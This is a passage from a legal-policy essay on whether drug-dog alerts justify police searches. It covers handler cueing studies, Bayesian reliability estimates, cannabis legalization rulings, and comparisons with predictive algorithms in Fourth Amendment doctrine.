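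The sample also leaves out most of the drivers with the best complaint, because a driver has evidence to suppress only if police find something and prosecutors charge him. If Wheetley had stopped Harris only the second time, he would have searched the truck and found nothing, and probably no judge would have asked whether Aldo was reliable.

### What counts as an alert

The presumption applies once a dog has alerted, but courts disagree about what counts as an alert. Trainers usually teach a dog to give a final response, such as sitting or scratching, when it has located an odour. Before that, a dog that notices something may stiffen, pull on the leash or pause. *Such Good Boys* distinguishes "hard" alerts, which are the trained response, from "casting", in which the dog briefly stops at something and then moves on.

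Two federal appeals courts, each covering a region called a circuit, seemed to disagree about what behaviour from a dog justifies a search. In *United States v. Rivas* (1998), the Fifth Circuit, which includes Texas, required more than casting. In *United States v. Braddy* (2021), the Eleventh Circuit, which includes Florida, upheld a search that found cocaine although the dogs had not reached their trained final alerts. According to *Far-Fetched Uses of Drug Detection Dog Alerts*, a note on *Braddy*, the officers had recognised other behaviour as a sign of drugs.

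In April 2026 the Fifth Circuit held in *United States v. Conchas-Mancilla* (FindLaw) that a drug dog's untrained reaction can be enough to justify a search if all the circumstances support it. At a Texas immigration checkpoint, a Border Patrol dog named Badi kept straining to get under a car's rear bumper and barked when the car moved off, but he never gave his trained response. Agents found 17.4 kilograms of cocaine inside the bumper, and the court upheld the search. Badi had an excellent record and his behaviour was hard to miss, so the ruling does not necessarily cover a dog that pauses for a second beside a wheel.

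State judges are also divided. The Idaho courts hold that police can have probable cause without a final response from the dog. In a Kansas case, the trial judge, as trier of fact, watched the video of a dog called Turbo and rejected the idea that he had given a final response or even tried to.

*Such Good Boys* argues that courts should insist on the hard alert. The best reason may be that a dog may have been certified only on obvious alerts. Under the National Police Canine Association's standards, a dog must find hidden drugs in two rooms and two vehicles, and its alerts "must be obvious to the Certifying Officials". But the Fifth Circuit's definition of an untrained alert, which the police-policy company Lexipol quotes, includes a change of posture that "may not be recognizable to every observer" as long as the handler recognises it. A dog could therefore justify a search with behaviour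 too faint to have earned its certificate. This may not apply to every certifier, and it hardly matters for a dog as emphatic as Badi, but it is a good reason not to extend the presumption to faint reactions.

### Dogs trained on a drug that is now legal

Both *Place* and *Caballes* rested on the premise that the dog responds only to things that are illegal to possess. That premise fails for a dog trained to detect marijuana in a state where adults may legally possess some. In *People v. Gadberry* (2019), a Colorado Supreme Court case, a dog named Talu alerted to a truck, and the officers could not tell whether she had smelled methamphetamine, which is never legal, or marijuana, which sometimes is.

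On the same day, the Colorado Supreme Court held by four votes to three in a companion case, *People v. McKnight* (2019), that a sniff by a dog trained to detect marijuana is a search under the state's constitution, because the dog can detect lawful activity. Police must therefore have probable cause before they use the dog, which defeats most of the purpose of using one. The American Judges Association's *To Sniff Out Pot With Dogs In Colorado, Police Need Probable Cause* (2019) notes that the ruling widened the gap between state and federal enforcement. The ruling nevertheless follows the reasoning of *Caballes* quite closely, since Stevens had approved of the dog in that case because, unlike the thermal camera, it could not detect anything lawful.

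In *Stephon Ford v. State of Florida* (2025), Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal held that a dog's alert could not be the only ground for a search if the dog could not distinguish illegal marijuana from medical marijuana or hemp, a legal form of cannabis. The court still upheld Ford's conviction, because the trial judge had followed the precedents of the time. WGCU (2025) reports that the new rule applies in the court's district, which includes Jacksonville and Ocala. That October, Cannabis Science and Technology (2025) reported that the case was going to the state's supreme court.

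Other courts have kept the presumption. Tennessee's supreme court accepted that dogs cannot tell hemp from marijuana but still upheld a search based on an alert, according to *Florida* (2025), a report by NORML, which campaigns for legal marijuana. The federal Sixth Circuit applied *Harris* similarly in December 2025, as the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Saine* (2026) explains.

These courts may not all be answering the same question. A sniff is a search if the dog can reveal anything lawful, so it is enough that the dog is trained to detect one legal substance. Whether an alert provides probable cause depends on how likely it is that the dog has smelled something illegal, and that likelihood falls as more drivers carry legal cannabis. An alert might still be good evidence in a state that allows only hemp, but much weaker evidence where most adults may carry an ounce of marijuana.

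A legislature can change overnight what officers should look for, but a drug dog will keep alerting to the odours people chose for it years earlier. *Marijuana Legalization and the Future of Drug-Sniffing Dogs* points out that nobody can train a dog to alert only to illegal amounts, and suggests that departments may have to retrain or retire dogs that know the smell of marijuana.

### Who holds which power

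The Supreme Court holds the widest power because it chose the rule, and it is the best candidate for the giver in this delegation. American judges have authority to say what counts as probable cause, and in *Harris* they left somebody else to settle whether a particular car smells of drugs. The answer changes what police may do. Courts can also limit the power or take it back, as those in Colorado and Florida partly did over cannabis. All four conditions for delegation therefore hold.

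It is less clear who the delegate is. In *Jardines*, Kagan called drug dogs "highly trained tools of law enforcement" and compared them to powerful binoculars. But someone looking through binoculars sees the object and can describe it, whereas Wheetley smelled nothing and could only interpret Aldo's behaviour. In a case excerpted in Case Clips (2026), an Indiana appeals court similarly said that an officer who smells marijuana can explain what he noticed but a dog cannot, so courts have to rely on the dog's training, certification and record.

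The dog and its handler share the trigger power, in proportions that depend on what the court accepts as an alert. Suppose a hundred handlers watched the same dog. If it sat down and stared at the door, nearly all of them would report an alert, and they would be doing little more than passing on the dog's signal. If it only slowed down and lifted its head, they would probably disagree, and the one on duty would be deciding whether the police could search. A court therefore leaves most of the trigger power with the dog if it insists on the trained response, and gives most of it to the handler if it accepts any change the handler recognises. The Kansas judge who watched the video took back some of the handler's power.

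The handler also chooses which cars the dog sniffs, and after *Caballes* he needs no reason for his choice as long as the stop is lawful and he does not prolong it. Often he or a colleague carries out the search, and he can still let the driver go after an alert. At the roadside, the police can act on an alert without anyone else's approval. The alert on Place's suitcase was closer to advice, because the police took it to a magistrate, who could have refused the warrant.

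A certifier makes no decision about any particular car, and Drug Beat knew nothing about Harris's truck. But its approval of a dog works like a default, because courts will rely on it unless a defendant produces evidence against it. The Supreme Court did not define a "bona fide" certifier, and it accepted recent training in place of certification, so a police force can in effect vouch for its own dogs. US Customs and Border Protection certified Badi, and its agents also interpreted his behaviour and searched the car.

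A dog's failure to alert does not cancel probable cause that officers already have. The Fifth Circuit cited its own earlier ruling to this effect when it upheld the search of the car with cocaine in its bumper. If Aldo had walked past the truck without reacting, Wheetley could still have searched it if he had found another ground for doing so. A driver therefore cannot rely on a drug dog's silence in the way that people can rely on a rat's silence when they decide to walk across a field it has crossed.

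## How much a dog's alert tells, and how much of it comes from the handler

Under the *Harris* presumption, a court can accept a trained dog's alert as probable cause without estimating how likely the car was to contain drugs. That likelihood depends on the dog's hit rate (how often it alerts when drugs are present), its false-alert rate (how often it alerts when they are absent), and the base rate (the share of cars that contain drugs).

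### Two thousand cars

Suppose police lead a dog around 2,000 cars, and 5% of them, or 100, contain drugs. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-alert rate of 10%, the dog alerts to 90 of those 100 cars and to 190 of the other 1,900. Police who search all 280 cars find drugs in 90, so an alert means about a 32% chance of drugs. Although the dog is right about 90% of the cars, most of its alerts are wrong because so few cars contain drugs.

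Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the same answer in odds:

odds after the alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false-alert rate)

The odds that a car contains drugs are 1 to 19 before the alert. The ratio of the two rates, 90 to 10, is 9, so an alert multiplies the odds by 9, to 9 to 19, or 9 chances in 28. A dog that alerted to every car would never miss any drugs, but its ratio would be 1, so its alerts would not change the odds.

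Suppose the handler suspects every driver, and his suspicion raises the hit rate to 95% and the false-alert rate to 50%, perhaps because the dog responds to his behaviour or because he sees alerts that aren't there. The ratio of the two rates falls to 1.9. The dog alerts to 95 cars with drugs and 950 without, so a car it alerts to has only about a 9% chance of containing drugs. A handler who recorded only his finds, as Wheetley more or less did, would think the dog had improved, because it found drugs in five more cars. His records would leave out the 760 additional searches of cars without drugs.

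This calculation gives no weight to the handler's suspicion, which may itself be evidence. Suppose that 10% of the drivers a handler suspects are carrying drugs. An alert from the first dog, which his suspicion does not affect, would raise the chance that a suspected driver is carrying drugs to 50%. An alert from the second would raise it to about 17%. If a dog alerted whenever its handler was suspicious, its alert would leave the chance at 10%.

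In that case the handler has asked the dog a question and got back his own belief. The alert lets him lawfully search a car that he could not have searched on a 10% hunch. A judge who weighs all the circumstances may even count the same belief twice. Clayton Harris's nervousness and Aldo's alert, for example, are not fully separate pieces of evidence if the nervousness made Wheetley suspicious and his suspicion contributed to the alert.

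### Red paper in a church

The figures of 95% and 50% are invented, but researchers have tried to find out how much a handler's belief matters. The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany that people believed could count. He was actually responding to tiny, unconscious movements in the posture and faces of his trainer and the onlookers.

Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011), in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, looked for a similar effect in 18 certified law-enforcement teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both. According to UC Davis (2011), where the researchers worked, they chose a church because it was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that in two of the rooms red paper marked the location of one. No room contained a target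 scent. One room had neither paper nor decoys, one had only the paper, one had only hidden decoys (sausage and tennis balls) to attract the dogs, and one had the paper marking a decoy. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, and an observer recorded where the handler reported an alert.

The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. *False Alerts* (Erowid, 2011), an article on a drug-information site that is hostile to drug dogs, reports that only 21 of the 144 searches ended without an alert. In the rooms with red paper, handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. The red paper influenced where the alerts came more than the sausage and tennis balls did.

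The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, so people go a bit too far when they cite the study as proof that suspicion creates false alerts. The paper placed in some of the rooms seems mainly to have drawn alerts towards it, although searches in rooms without it were more likely to end correctly, with no alert at all. The handlers also had reason to expect a scent in every room, so nobody knows how many false alerts the same teams would have given in a room the handlers believed had no scent.

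It is also unclear whether the dogs or the handlers made the mistakes. A handler might have lingered by the paper until the dog sat down, or the dog may have paused there and the handler called it an alert. Either mistake can lead police to search a driver's car, but the remedies differ. Better training might teach a dog to ignore its handler, whereas if handlers read too much into a pause, courts have one more reason to insist that the dog give its trained response.

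Lit, who had once handled detection dogs, wanted someone to repeat the experiment with cameras. Seven years after the study, she was calling it "a real career-ender", according to the public broadcaster WSIU. An article on animallaw.info argues that handlers should take the results as a warning not to call alerts casually, but that the results can't support a blanket claim that alerts never justify a search. That seems right, since the experiment had 18 teams and involved deliberately lying to the handlers.

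### Knowing how many scents to look for

Drugs in a real car aren't marked with red paper, so DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, tested a milder form of knowledge and filmed the dogs. They recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams, which search for birch oil as a hobby. Each team searched three areas, typically the size of a classroom. The first two areas held one target each, and the third held none. About half of the handlers knew that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. The rest did not know how many targets there were.

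Sport teams that did not know the number searched the empty area for 69 seconds longer than those that did, and their dogs looked back at the handlers about three times as often. But among both sport and professional teams, those that did not know the number gave no more false alerts there than those that did.

Eight of the 20 professional teams (40%) and about half of the sport teams gave a false alert in the empty area. The professionals' rate was four times that of the first dog in the example of 2,000 cars. Eight sport handlers had found both targets and knew there were only two, yet two of them still called an alert in the last area.

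The experiment is also weaker evidence about belief than Lit's. It had only ten professional teams in each group. When DeChant and colleagues asked the handlers afterwards how strongly they had expected to find something in the third area, the two groups gave similar answers, so the instructions may not have changed what they believed. Knowing the number of targets also doesn't give a handler a particular spot to stare at. The two studies are compatible if a handler's belief does the most harm when it is strong and tied to one place, as it may be when an officer has already decided that a certain driver is hiding something.

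The films also suggest that handlers sometimes overlook what their dogs have found. Professional teams missed half of the targets in the first area and 35% in the second. When they missed one, the dog had sniffed at the hiding place for about 9.5 seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby. This gives some support to courts that accept untrained reactions as well as final responses. But DeChant and colleagues warn that a handler who strongly expects a find might turn the same kind of long sniff into a false alert.

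### Tests where nobody knows the answer

Most tests of detection dogs are single-blind, meaning that the handler does not know where the targets are but the evaluator does. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* explains that the evaluator's behaviour can then reveal the answer to both the dog and the handler. In a double-blind test, as NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* defines it, neither the handler nor the assessor knows whether there is a target or where it is, which is also the situation in a roadside search.

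DeChant and colleagues compared the two kinds of test with 14 of their professional teams and all 39 sport teams, and found similar accuracy in both. But the judge was a researcher who knew about Clever Hans and took care not to give cues. In the searches they called double-blind, she faced the wall but still knew where the target was, so these searches did not meet NIST's definition.

A much larger comparison found a clear difference. Quigley-McBride and colleagues analysed six years of narcotics certification tests, from 2012 to 2017, with 133 teams and 667 first attempts. Their abstract, which appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing* (2026), gives these pass rates:

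| Search | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

For vehicles, the failure rate therefore rose from 6% to 28%. Behaviorist Book Club, a site for behaviour analysts, concludes that the handlers had been reading cues from the evaluators. This is plausible but may not be the only explanation, because many teams that failed a double-blind test passed on a second attempt. They may have been unused to searching without knowing how many targets there were. But police dog teams search that way every day, so a team that needs practice at it was not ready when it passed the easier test. The same doubt applies to Aldo's flawless training logs.

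According to WSIU, a tester named Helfers rolls dice to decide where to hide the drugs, so that handlers can't guess a pattern. Sometimes this results in several searches in a row with no drugs. Helfers recalls that some new teams failed such a sequence because they "didn't trust their dog" and kept working a car after the dog had shown no interest in it. He has trouble persuading handlers to accept his method, because they dislike hearing that they may be cueing their dogs. Quigley-McBride and colleagues surveyed 20 handlers, who were more positive and thought double-blind tests were closer to real work.

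A handler can affect a dog's performance without distorting its alerts. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, nine dogs each worked with two handlers. They found significantly fewer targets with the second handler, and three of them would not work for that person. About 81% of alerts were correct with the first handler and 54% with the second, although with so few dogs this difference could be chance. One handler in *Insights from the field* (2026) contrasted dogs with guns, which fire the same way for anyone. A dog's scores therefore measure the dog and handler together, so Aldo's later training with Wheetley is stronger evidence about the pair who stopped Harris than his results with his earlier handler.

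### Fifty-six bomb-dog teams

Whether a team earns a certificate also depends on how hard the test is. In *Explosive detection canines in the field*, Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025) tried out a recent American standard for explosives dogs, which requires a team to find 90% of targets with a false-alert rate below 10%. They tested 56 working teams at three sites, using the standard's own searches and some more realistic scenarios. The table leaves out a separate test in which the dogs sniffed a row of boxes.

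| Trial | Teams | Standard: targets found | Standard: false alerts | Scenarios: targets found | Scenarios: false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southwest (office building) | 20 | 38% | 6% | 45% | 7% |
| Southeast (university) | 17 | 72% | 13% | 65% | 15% |
| West (prison) | 19 | 42% | 9% | 30% | 13% |

None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best found 88% of the targets with 6% false alerts. Teams in the southeast had both the most finds and the most false alerts, and Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that they were readier to call an alert. This may be sensible when searching for bombs, since a missed device is worse than an unnecessary evacuation. When a drug-dog handler is equally ready to call alerts, more drivers are searched needlessly.

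These lower false-alert rates can't be compared directly with the 40% in DeChant's empty area. Karpinsky and colleagues counted false alerts per blank or distracting object, whereas DeChant's figure is the share of teams that gave at least one false alert anywhere in the area. If a dog had a 9% chance of a false alert at each of ten objects, and these errors were independent, it would give at least one false alert in about 61% of searches. The chance of a false alert can build up in the same way when a dog searches a car, which has many seams and handles.

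Some of the errors seem to come from the way people train dogs. Dogs gave the most false alerts to Sharpies, the marker pens that trainers use to label containers of explosives. They also gave many to the anti-static bags in which trainers store explosives. A dog that alerts to these has learned its trainers' habits, and blindfolding the handler wouldn't prevent this kind of cueing. In the southwest, teams identified a taped parcel containing one explosive only 5% of the time on the first day, but 67% on the second. Many handlers said they normally practised with boxes that weren't taped shut. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that repetitive training makes it easy for dogs to find "cheats" (*New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*).

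These dogs were looking for explosives, several of which police have trouble getting for practice, so the results don't apply directly to drug dogs. The tests were only single-blind, which if anything should have made them easier. Other tasks may be harder still. In *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions* (2026), 70 teams that follow the scent of a particular person did no better than chance.

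### What police find after an alert

Records of real searches avoid the artificiality of experiments but are hard to interpret. Erowid reports that the Chicago Tribune examined data from traffic stops in 2011 and found that 44% of dog alerts led to drugs or drug equipment. A good dog and a badly cued one could both produce that figure. A dog that alerted to 90% of cars with drugs and 10% of cars without them would reach 44% if about 8% of the cars it sniffed contained drugs. A dog that alerted to 95% of cars with drugs and 50% of cars without them would reach 44% if about 29% contained drugs, but in that case the handler chose the cars well and the dog added little.

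The Tribune's figure was much lower for Hispanic drivers. Police may have taken dogs to Hispanic drivers' cars on weaker grounds, so that fewer of those cars had drugs in them. Or the handlers' suspicions may have produced more false alerts. The rate of finds alone can't separate these explanations, and both could be true.

California collects much better data on searches in general. Riesch and Raphael (2026), in *Racial Disparities in Searches During Police Stops*, analysed 4.7 million stops from 2023, of which almost 600,000 involved a search. Officers found contraband or evidence in 27% of the searches. The rate was highest for white people (30%) and lowest for Hispanic people (25%) and Middle Eastern and South Asian people (23%). But officers gave canine detection as a reason for fewer than 1% of the searches, so Riesch and Raphael leave it out of their tables. The figures therefore can't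 be used to work out how often dogs' alerts led to finds in California, for any race.

### The smell of drugs that are no longer there

Police often explain an unsuccessful search by saying that the dog smelled drug residue. The largest body of evidence on this comes from New South Wales, Australia, where the state ombudsman reviewed two years of data covering more than 10,000 alerts. Erowid reports that searches found drugs in 26% of cases, and that 60% of the people without drugs admitted some contact with cannabis or having been where others smoked it. If residue explained the alerts for all of that 60%, the dogs would have correctly detected an odour in roughly 70% of cases.

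That is probably too generous. Some of the admitted contact was months or even more than a year old, and the police maintained that the dogs were not trained to detect cannabis smoke. There is no comparison group. If 60% of the people whom the dogs ignored would have admitted the same thing, the admissions do not explain the alerts. The ombudsman also found that handlers rewarded dogs whether or not an alert was accurate, which would teach a dog to alert more often.

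Residue cannot easily explain the false alerts in Lit's church either. Even if someone had once carried drugs through the building, the smell would not have gathered around pieces of red paper. But residue must explain some false alerts on the street. *Canine detection for biodiversity protection* (2026), which describes dogs that search for trafficked wildlife, warns that controlled tests may leave out the residual odours of real workplaces. A false-alert rate measured in a clean training room may therefore understate the rate in a car park.

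Attributing an alert to leftover odor defends the dog's ability more than it justifies a search. Police search a car to find drugs that are in it now, so an alert to last month's cannabis counts as a false alert in Bayes's rule, even if the dog smelled it correctly. Treating it as a success would be reasonable only if the question were whether the driver had ever been near drugs, and the Fourth Amendment does not allow police to search a car to find that out.

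### Whether human error is worse

Jane Bambauer, a law professor, thinks critics hold dogs to a higher standard than they hold police. Officers' observations, such as that a suspect was pacing with bloodshot eyes, are also often wrong as evidence of drugs. In *Defending the Dog* (2013), she points out that searches under ordinary drug warrants, which rest on human observation, find drugs 38% to 61% of the time. The estimates she cites for dogs run from the Tribune's 44% up to 80%.

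She suspects that much of the hostility is really towards drug laws. In her online survey of 69 Americans, 60% of those asked about a drug dog that never made mistakes thought its sniff violated privacy, compared with 26.5% of those asked about an equally accurate dog that found dead bodies. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and a dog's mistakes cannot explain it.

Roadside searches by people are a closer comparison than warrant searches, where a judge has already reviewed the evidence, and the roadside figures help her case. According to the California Attorney General's *California Racial and Identity Profiling Advisory Board Releases Report*, searches based only on the driver's consent found contraband 20% of the time in 2024. But Riesch and Raphael found a rate of 59% when officers gave the smell of contraband as a reason, although officers could list several reasons for one search.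 Black people made up 19% of everyone searched but 40% of those searched because of a smell, so relying on an officer's sense of smell also raises concerns about bias.

Bambauer mainly argues that random error is fairer than human error, even if there is just as much of it, because of whom it harms. When officers act on suspicion, their mistakes always harm people who look suspicious to them. She says a dog's mistakes are "refreshingly democratic", provided that police use dogs evenly across the population.

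The argument depends on the dog acting independently of its handler. Bambauer admits that cueing would undermine it, but sets the problem aside because the evidence from the field was limited in 2013. That evidence is still limited, but the double-blind results make the problem harder to dismiss. Even a dog that ignored its handler completely would spread its mistakes only among the cars it sniffed, and after *Caballes* the handler chooses those cars. So at an ordinary traffic stop, an officer's suspicion can affect the outcome both when he decides to fetch the dog and when he interprets its behavior.

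Her proposed programme would remove the first of these. Every driver would start with an equal chance of being sniffed, and the police would publish where they used each dog and what they found after every alert. They would also set a maximum number of extra fruitless searches in advance, because even an accurate dog can cause many of them by sniffing cars so quickly. A department that set the maximum at 50 could have the first dog in the example sniff about 526 cars. If suspicion had raised the dog's false-alert rate to 50%, the department would have to stop after about 105 cars.

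## Alerts from algorithms compared with alerts from dogs

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, imagines a police officer who stops a car for rolling through a stop light. When she enters its licence plate, her computer reports that the car is likely carrying drugs, based on a predictive model known to be accurate 80% of the time. She opens the trunk on that basis and finds drugs. If a trained dog had alerted to the car, the *Harris* presumption would normally have justified the search. Legal scholars disagree about whether a program's alert should have the same effect.

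### What 80% accuracy means

An accuracy of 80% could mean that 80% of the cars the model flags contain drugs. Its alerts would be as good as the highest estimate for dogs that Bambauer cites. It could also mean that the model is right about 80% of all cars. Such a model would flag 80 cars with drugs and 380 without in the earlier example of 2,000 cars, 100 of which contained drugs, so only about 17% of its alerts would be correct. A company could truthfully sell either model as 80% accurate, so a court would need to know which one the officer had used.

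Berman argues that no statistical likelihood, even one from the better model, could justify a search by itself. Police also have to explain why they chose this person rather than any other. In her view, this explanation protects people's dignity and autonomy and gives them something to challenge.

Suppose a reliable study finds illegal drugs in 60% of the dormitory rooms at Harvard. That is probably more than probable cause requires, but Berman expects any judge to refuse a warrant for a particular room, because nothing distinguishes it from the others. A judge would treat a room differently if marijuana smoke were coming from under its door. If police then found no marijuana inside, something unusual would have to explain the smoke, whereas finding no drugs in a room chosen because of the study would only mean that the room was among the other 40%.

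In *Hassle*, Bambauer disputes this distinction between individual and statistical evidence. According to Berman, she would allow a category of searches if they succeeded often enough and troubled few enough innocent people. Bambauer also sees a benefit in enforcing drug laws among elite students, who normally escape them. Berman replies that a numerical threshold would hardly restrain the police, because so many people would exceed it that officers could still choose whom to search. Berman cites Justice Marshall's complaint that courts had, in different cases, found it suspicious to leave a plane first, last or in the middle.

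To show that people judge evidence through stories, Berman describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants were told about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of taxis were green and 15% were blue. A witness who was right 80% of the time had said that the taxi was blue. The correct chance that the witness was right was 41%, but participants put it at 80%. People came much closer to the correct answer when the two colours were equally common but green taxis had 85% of the accidents, perhaps because that suggested a story about bad drivers. The experiment is awkward support for Berman's rule, because the people without a story got the answer badly wrong.

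Her distinction still helps to explain why courts accept dogs. An alert is more like the smoke than the study, because the dog responds to this particar car, and a mistaken alert would need an explanation, such as residue or cueing. Some programs would pass the same test, such as one that recognised the outline of a gun in an X-ray of a suitcase, because it would also be responding to the gun itself. The model in Berman's example can show only that cars like this one often carry drugs, unless its data include something about what is in the trunk.

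### An algorithm designed like a dog sniff

A 2014 note in the Harvard Law Review, *Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, would allow some algorithmic searches of the whole population's records. It opens with a search that goes wrong, in which a government algorithm flags somebody who bought fertiliser and a large truck and emailed a Lebanese address. An agent pulls the person's bank records, purchases and browsing history, and finds that he is a farmer who was asking an uncle for advice. The agent also learns the farmer's religion, that he likes Steven Seagal films, and that he is having an affair.

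The note takes four features from the Supreme Court's dog cases and applies them to algorithms:

1. The algorithm analyses only information that the government has obtained lawfully, as a dog sniffs the air outside a car.
2. It recognises only illegal activity.
3. Nobody sees any private information until the algorithm has established probable cause.
4. It has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it seldom flags innocent people.

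The note also assumes that a magistrate would have to approve the search. The program would give an agent an anonymous summary of the incriminating facts, and the agent would use it to apply for a warrant. The program's power would be much less than Aldo's at the roadside, and closer to that of the dog that sniffed Raymond Place's suitcases.

The second feature is the hardest to achieve. A drug dog responds to the odour of a few substances, whereas everything the algorithm detected about the farmer, including his purchase of fertiliser, was legal. The note acknowledges that a sophisticated algorithm might also have to infer private facts, such as people's sexual orientation, to distinguish a brothel's customers from shoppers at the grocery store downstairs. It argues that this matters less if no human sees these inferences before there is probable cause. That protects people's secrets from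 the agent, but someone could still face a search partly because of his sexual orientation.

Inferring crime from lawful purchases undermines the argument that an algorithm's work is not a search. *Caballes* rested on the idea that a dog's sniff reveals only contraband, and Colorado's supreme court stopped applying that reasoning to dogs that could also detect legal marijuana. The algorithm is in much the same position because it also picks up legal activity.

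The note does not specify how low the false-positive rate should be, but the number of false alerts also depends on how many people are searched. Suppose an algorithm flags only one innocent person in a thousand, which is far better than any dog in the previous section. If police run it on 200 million people, it will flag about 200,000 innocent ones. Even if it catches all 1,000 real offenders among them, only about one alert in 200 will be correct. According to the note, drug dogs in New York's Penn Station do not seem to alarm civil libertarians, but those dogs sniff only the people who pass them.

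### Finding facts and drawing conclusions

Rich (2016), in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment*, identifies a deeper difference between algorithms and dogs. Judging suspicion means establishing the facts and then deciding whether they amount to reasonable suspicion or probable cause. Rich argues that programs trained to identify likely criminals take part in the second step, which was "previously the sole province of human actors".

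This is a strong reason to resist the dog analogy. Aldo indicated only that he had smelled a drug, and people decided what that justified. A program that combines someone's purchases, travel and phone calls into a prediction has already weighed the facts. In the terms of the earlier table, a dog has only a trigger, but such a program also has some choice of the rule, because its training determines which facts count and how much.

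*Harris* weakens the contrast, since its presumption lets courts accept a trained dog's alert without weighing much else. But judges created that presumption knowing what drug dogs are trained to find, and they can change it. With a suspicion algorithm, nobody may know which combinations of facts have become grounds for a search. Rich concludes that existing Fourth Amendment doctrine cannot deal adequately with suspicion algorithms, and proposes safeguards outside the courts to make sure the programs are accurate and effective.

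### Whether the police must explain the alert

*Plausible Cause* (Brennan-Marquez, 2017) uses an imaginary "Contraband Detector" to question whether high, well-documented accuracy is enough to justify a search warrant. The detector uses more than a hundred variables to locate homes containing illegal weapons, and its accuracy has risen from 30% to about 80%. It displays an address in New York without giving a reason, and the police ask a judge for a warrant. If the accuracy rate were sufficient, the judge would have nothing to do, and an "Automatic Warrant Machine" could issue the warrant instead.

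Brennan-Marquez would refuse the warrant. In his view, the police must explain why the facts suggest a crime, so that a judge can compare their explanation with the best innocent one. His main example is Andrew Sokolow, whom federal agents stopped at Honolulu airport. Sokolow had paid $2,100 for plane tickets in $20 bills and had flown more than 20 hours round trip to spend 48 hours in Miami. He seemed nervous, had checked no luggage and appeared to be using a false name. Each fact could be innocent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that together they justified the stop. Brennan-Marquez suggests that an innocent explanation might have prevailed if it had been Super Bowl weekend in Miami.

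Brennan-Marquez accepts dogs and radar guns as evidence. A dog's alert may mean that the car contains drugs or that the dog made a mistake, so the police need grounds to think the dog was reliable this time as well as in general. A judge could reject an alert from Bosco, the dog that kept losing interest in the heat, even if his training record was excellent. But Brennan-Marquez rules out black-box programs, whose workings nobody can see, and transparent programs too complex for a person to follow.

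Andrew Selbst replied the same year in *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords* (2017), objecting that the Contraband Detector is unrealistically opaque because the judge learns only an address and a success rate. People can test a real black box by changing its inputs and watching the output. For example, they can check whether a program treats races differently by varying the race in the data and holding the rest constant, with some allowance for factors correlated with race.

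Selbst also thinks it makes little sense to demand an explanation without saying what it should explain. When police act on an anonymous tip, the Supreme Court wants signs that the tip is reliable. It has accepted a tip that police partly confirmed, without asking exactly how the informant knew. The equivalent questions for a program are whether its past predictions were right and whether outsiders can audit it, neither of which requires a judge to follow the calculation.

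The comparison with dogs supports Selbst on this point. Nobody can trace how an odour in a dog's nose leads it to sit down, so courts rely on tests instead. Brennan-Marquez could answer that we at least know what a drug dog is responding to, so it makes sense to infer drugs from an alert even if the biology is obscure. That distinction is fair, but it requires the police to know only what information a program uses, not how it weighs every item.

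Selbst would also keep the judge. A model's inputs may not include the fact that it was Super Bowl weekend, and a person who knows this can add it. If the inputs already include it, counting it again would be a mistake, so the judge needs to see them. Clayton Harris's judge had no comparable list of inputs to show whether Wheetley's suspicion had already contributed to Aldo's alert.

### Differences in practice

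The table compares a drug dog with a program that flags people or cars.

| | Drug dog | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowness of target | A few odours chosen in training | Potentially any offence, often inferred from lawful behaviour |
| Opacity | Nobody can ask the dog what it smelled | People may be able to inspect the inputs and code but not follow the calculation |
| Testability | Trainers hide drugs and count the finds | Testers can run thousands of cases, if they know the right answers |
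| Consistency | Varies with heat, tiredness and handler | Usually repeats its answer until someone changes the program or data |
| Scale | One car at a time | Millions of people in one search |
| Sensitivity to the user's beliefs | A handler can cue the dog or misread it | The user can choose the input and misread the result, and old suspicions can affect the training data |
| Records kept | Whatever the handler writes down | Every search and result, if someone sets the system to keep them |

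The dog analogy works best when applied to testing. Judges can rely on a dog or a program without understanding how it works if somebody has measured how often it is right in similar conditions. Programs should be easier to test because they do not get tired and the tester can repeat a trial exactly. According to Selbst, developers usually hold back about 10% of their data to check a model's predictions against known results.

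A program that predicts crime, though, is harder to test than Aldo, whose trainers had hidden the drugs themselves. The known results for such a program come largely from past police work, and nobody knows whether the cars that police never searched contained drugs. Justice Kagan objected to a dog's field records for the same reason. Facial recognition is easier to test because testers can use photographs of people whose identities they already know.

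Consistency is only partly an advantage. If one dog alerts to a car, police could check with another, but running the same photograph through the same program again would probably produce the same mistake. A program can also change suddenly. The Contraband Detector rose from 30% to 80%, but an update could instead make a program worse, and a certificate for last year's version would be little evidence of how well today's works.

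A program can't respond to its user's facial expressions, so it avoids the kind of cueing that fooled people about Clever Hans. If it checks every passing car, it also removes the handler's choice of which cars the dog sniffs. But people's beliefs can still influence the program while it is being developed. Selbst warns that data are not neutral and that developers' choices affect accuracy and fairness. If officers mostly searched young men's cars, for example, most of the drugs in their records would have come from young men, and a model trained on those records might flag young men's cars more often.

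The most useful improvement algorithms could offer over dogs would be better records. Wheetley wrote down only the alerts that led to arrests, while a program could log every alert and every car it cleared. Courts would still need somebody to record what each search found. Companies also sometimes refuse to disclose how their systems work, claiming trade secrecy.

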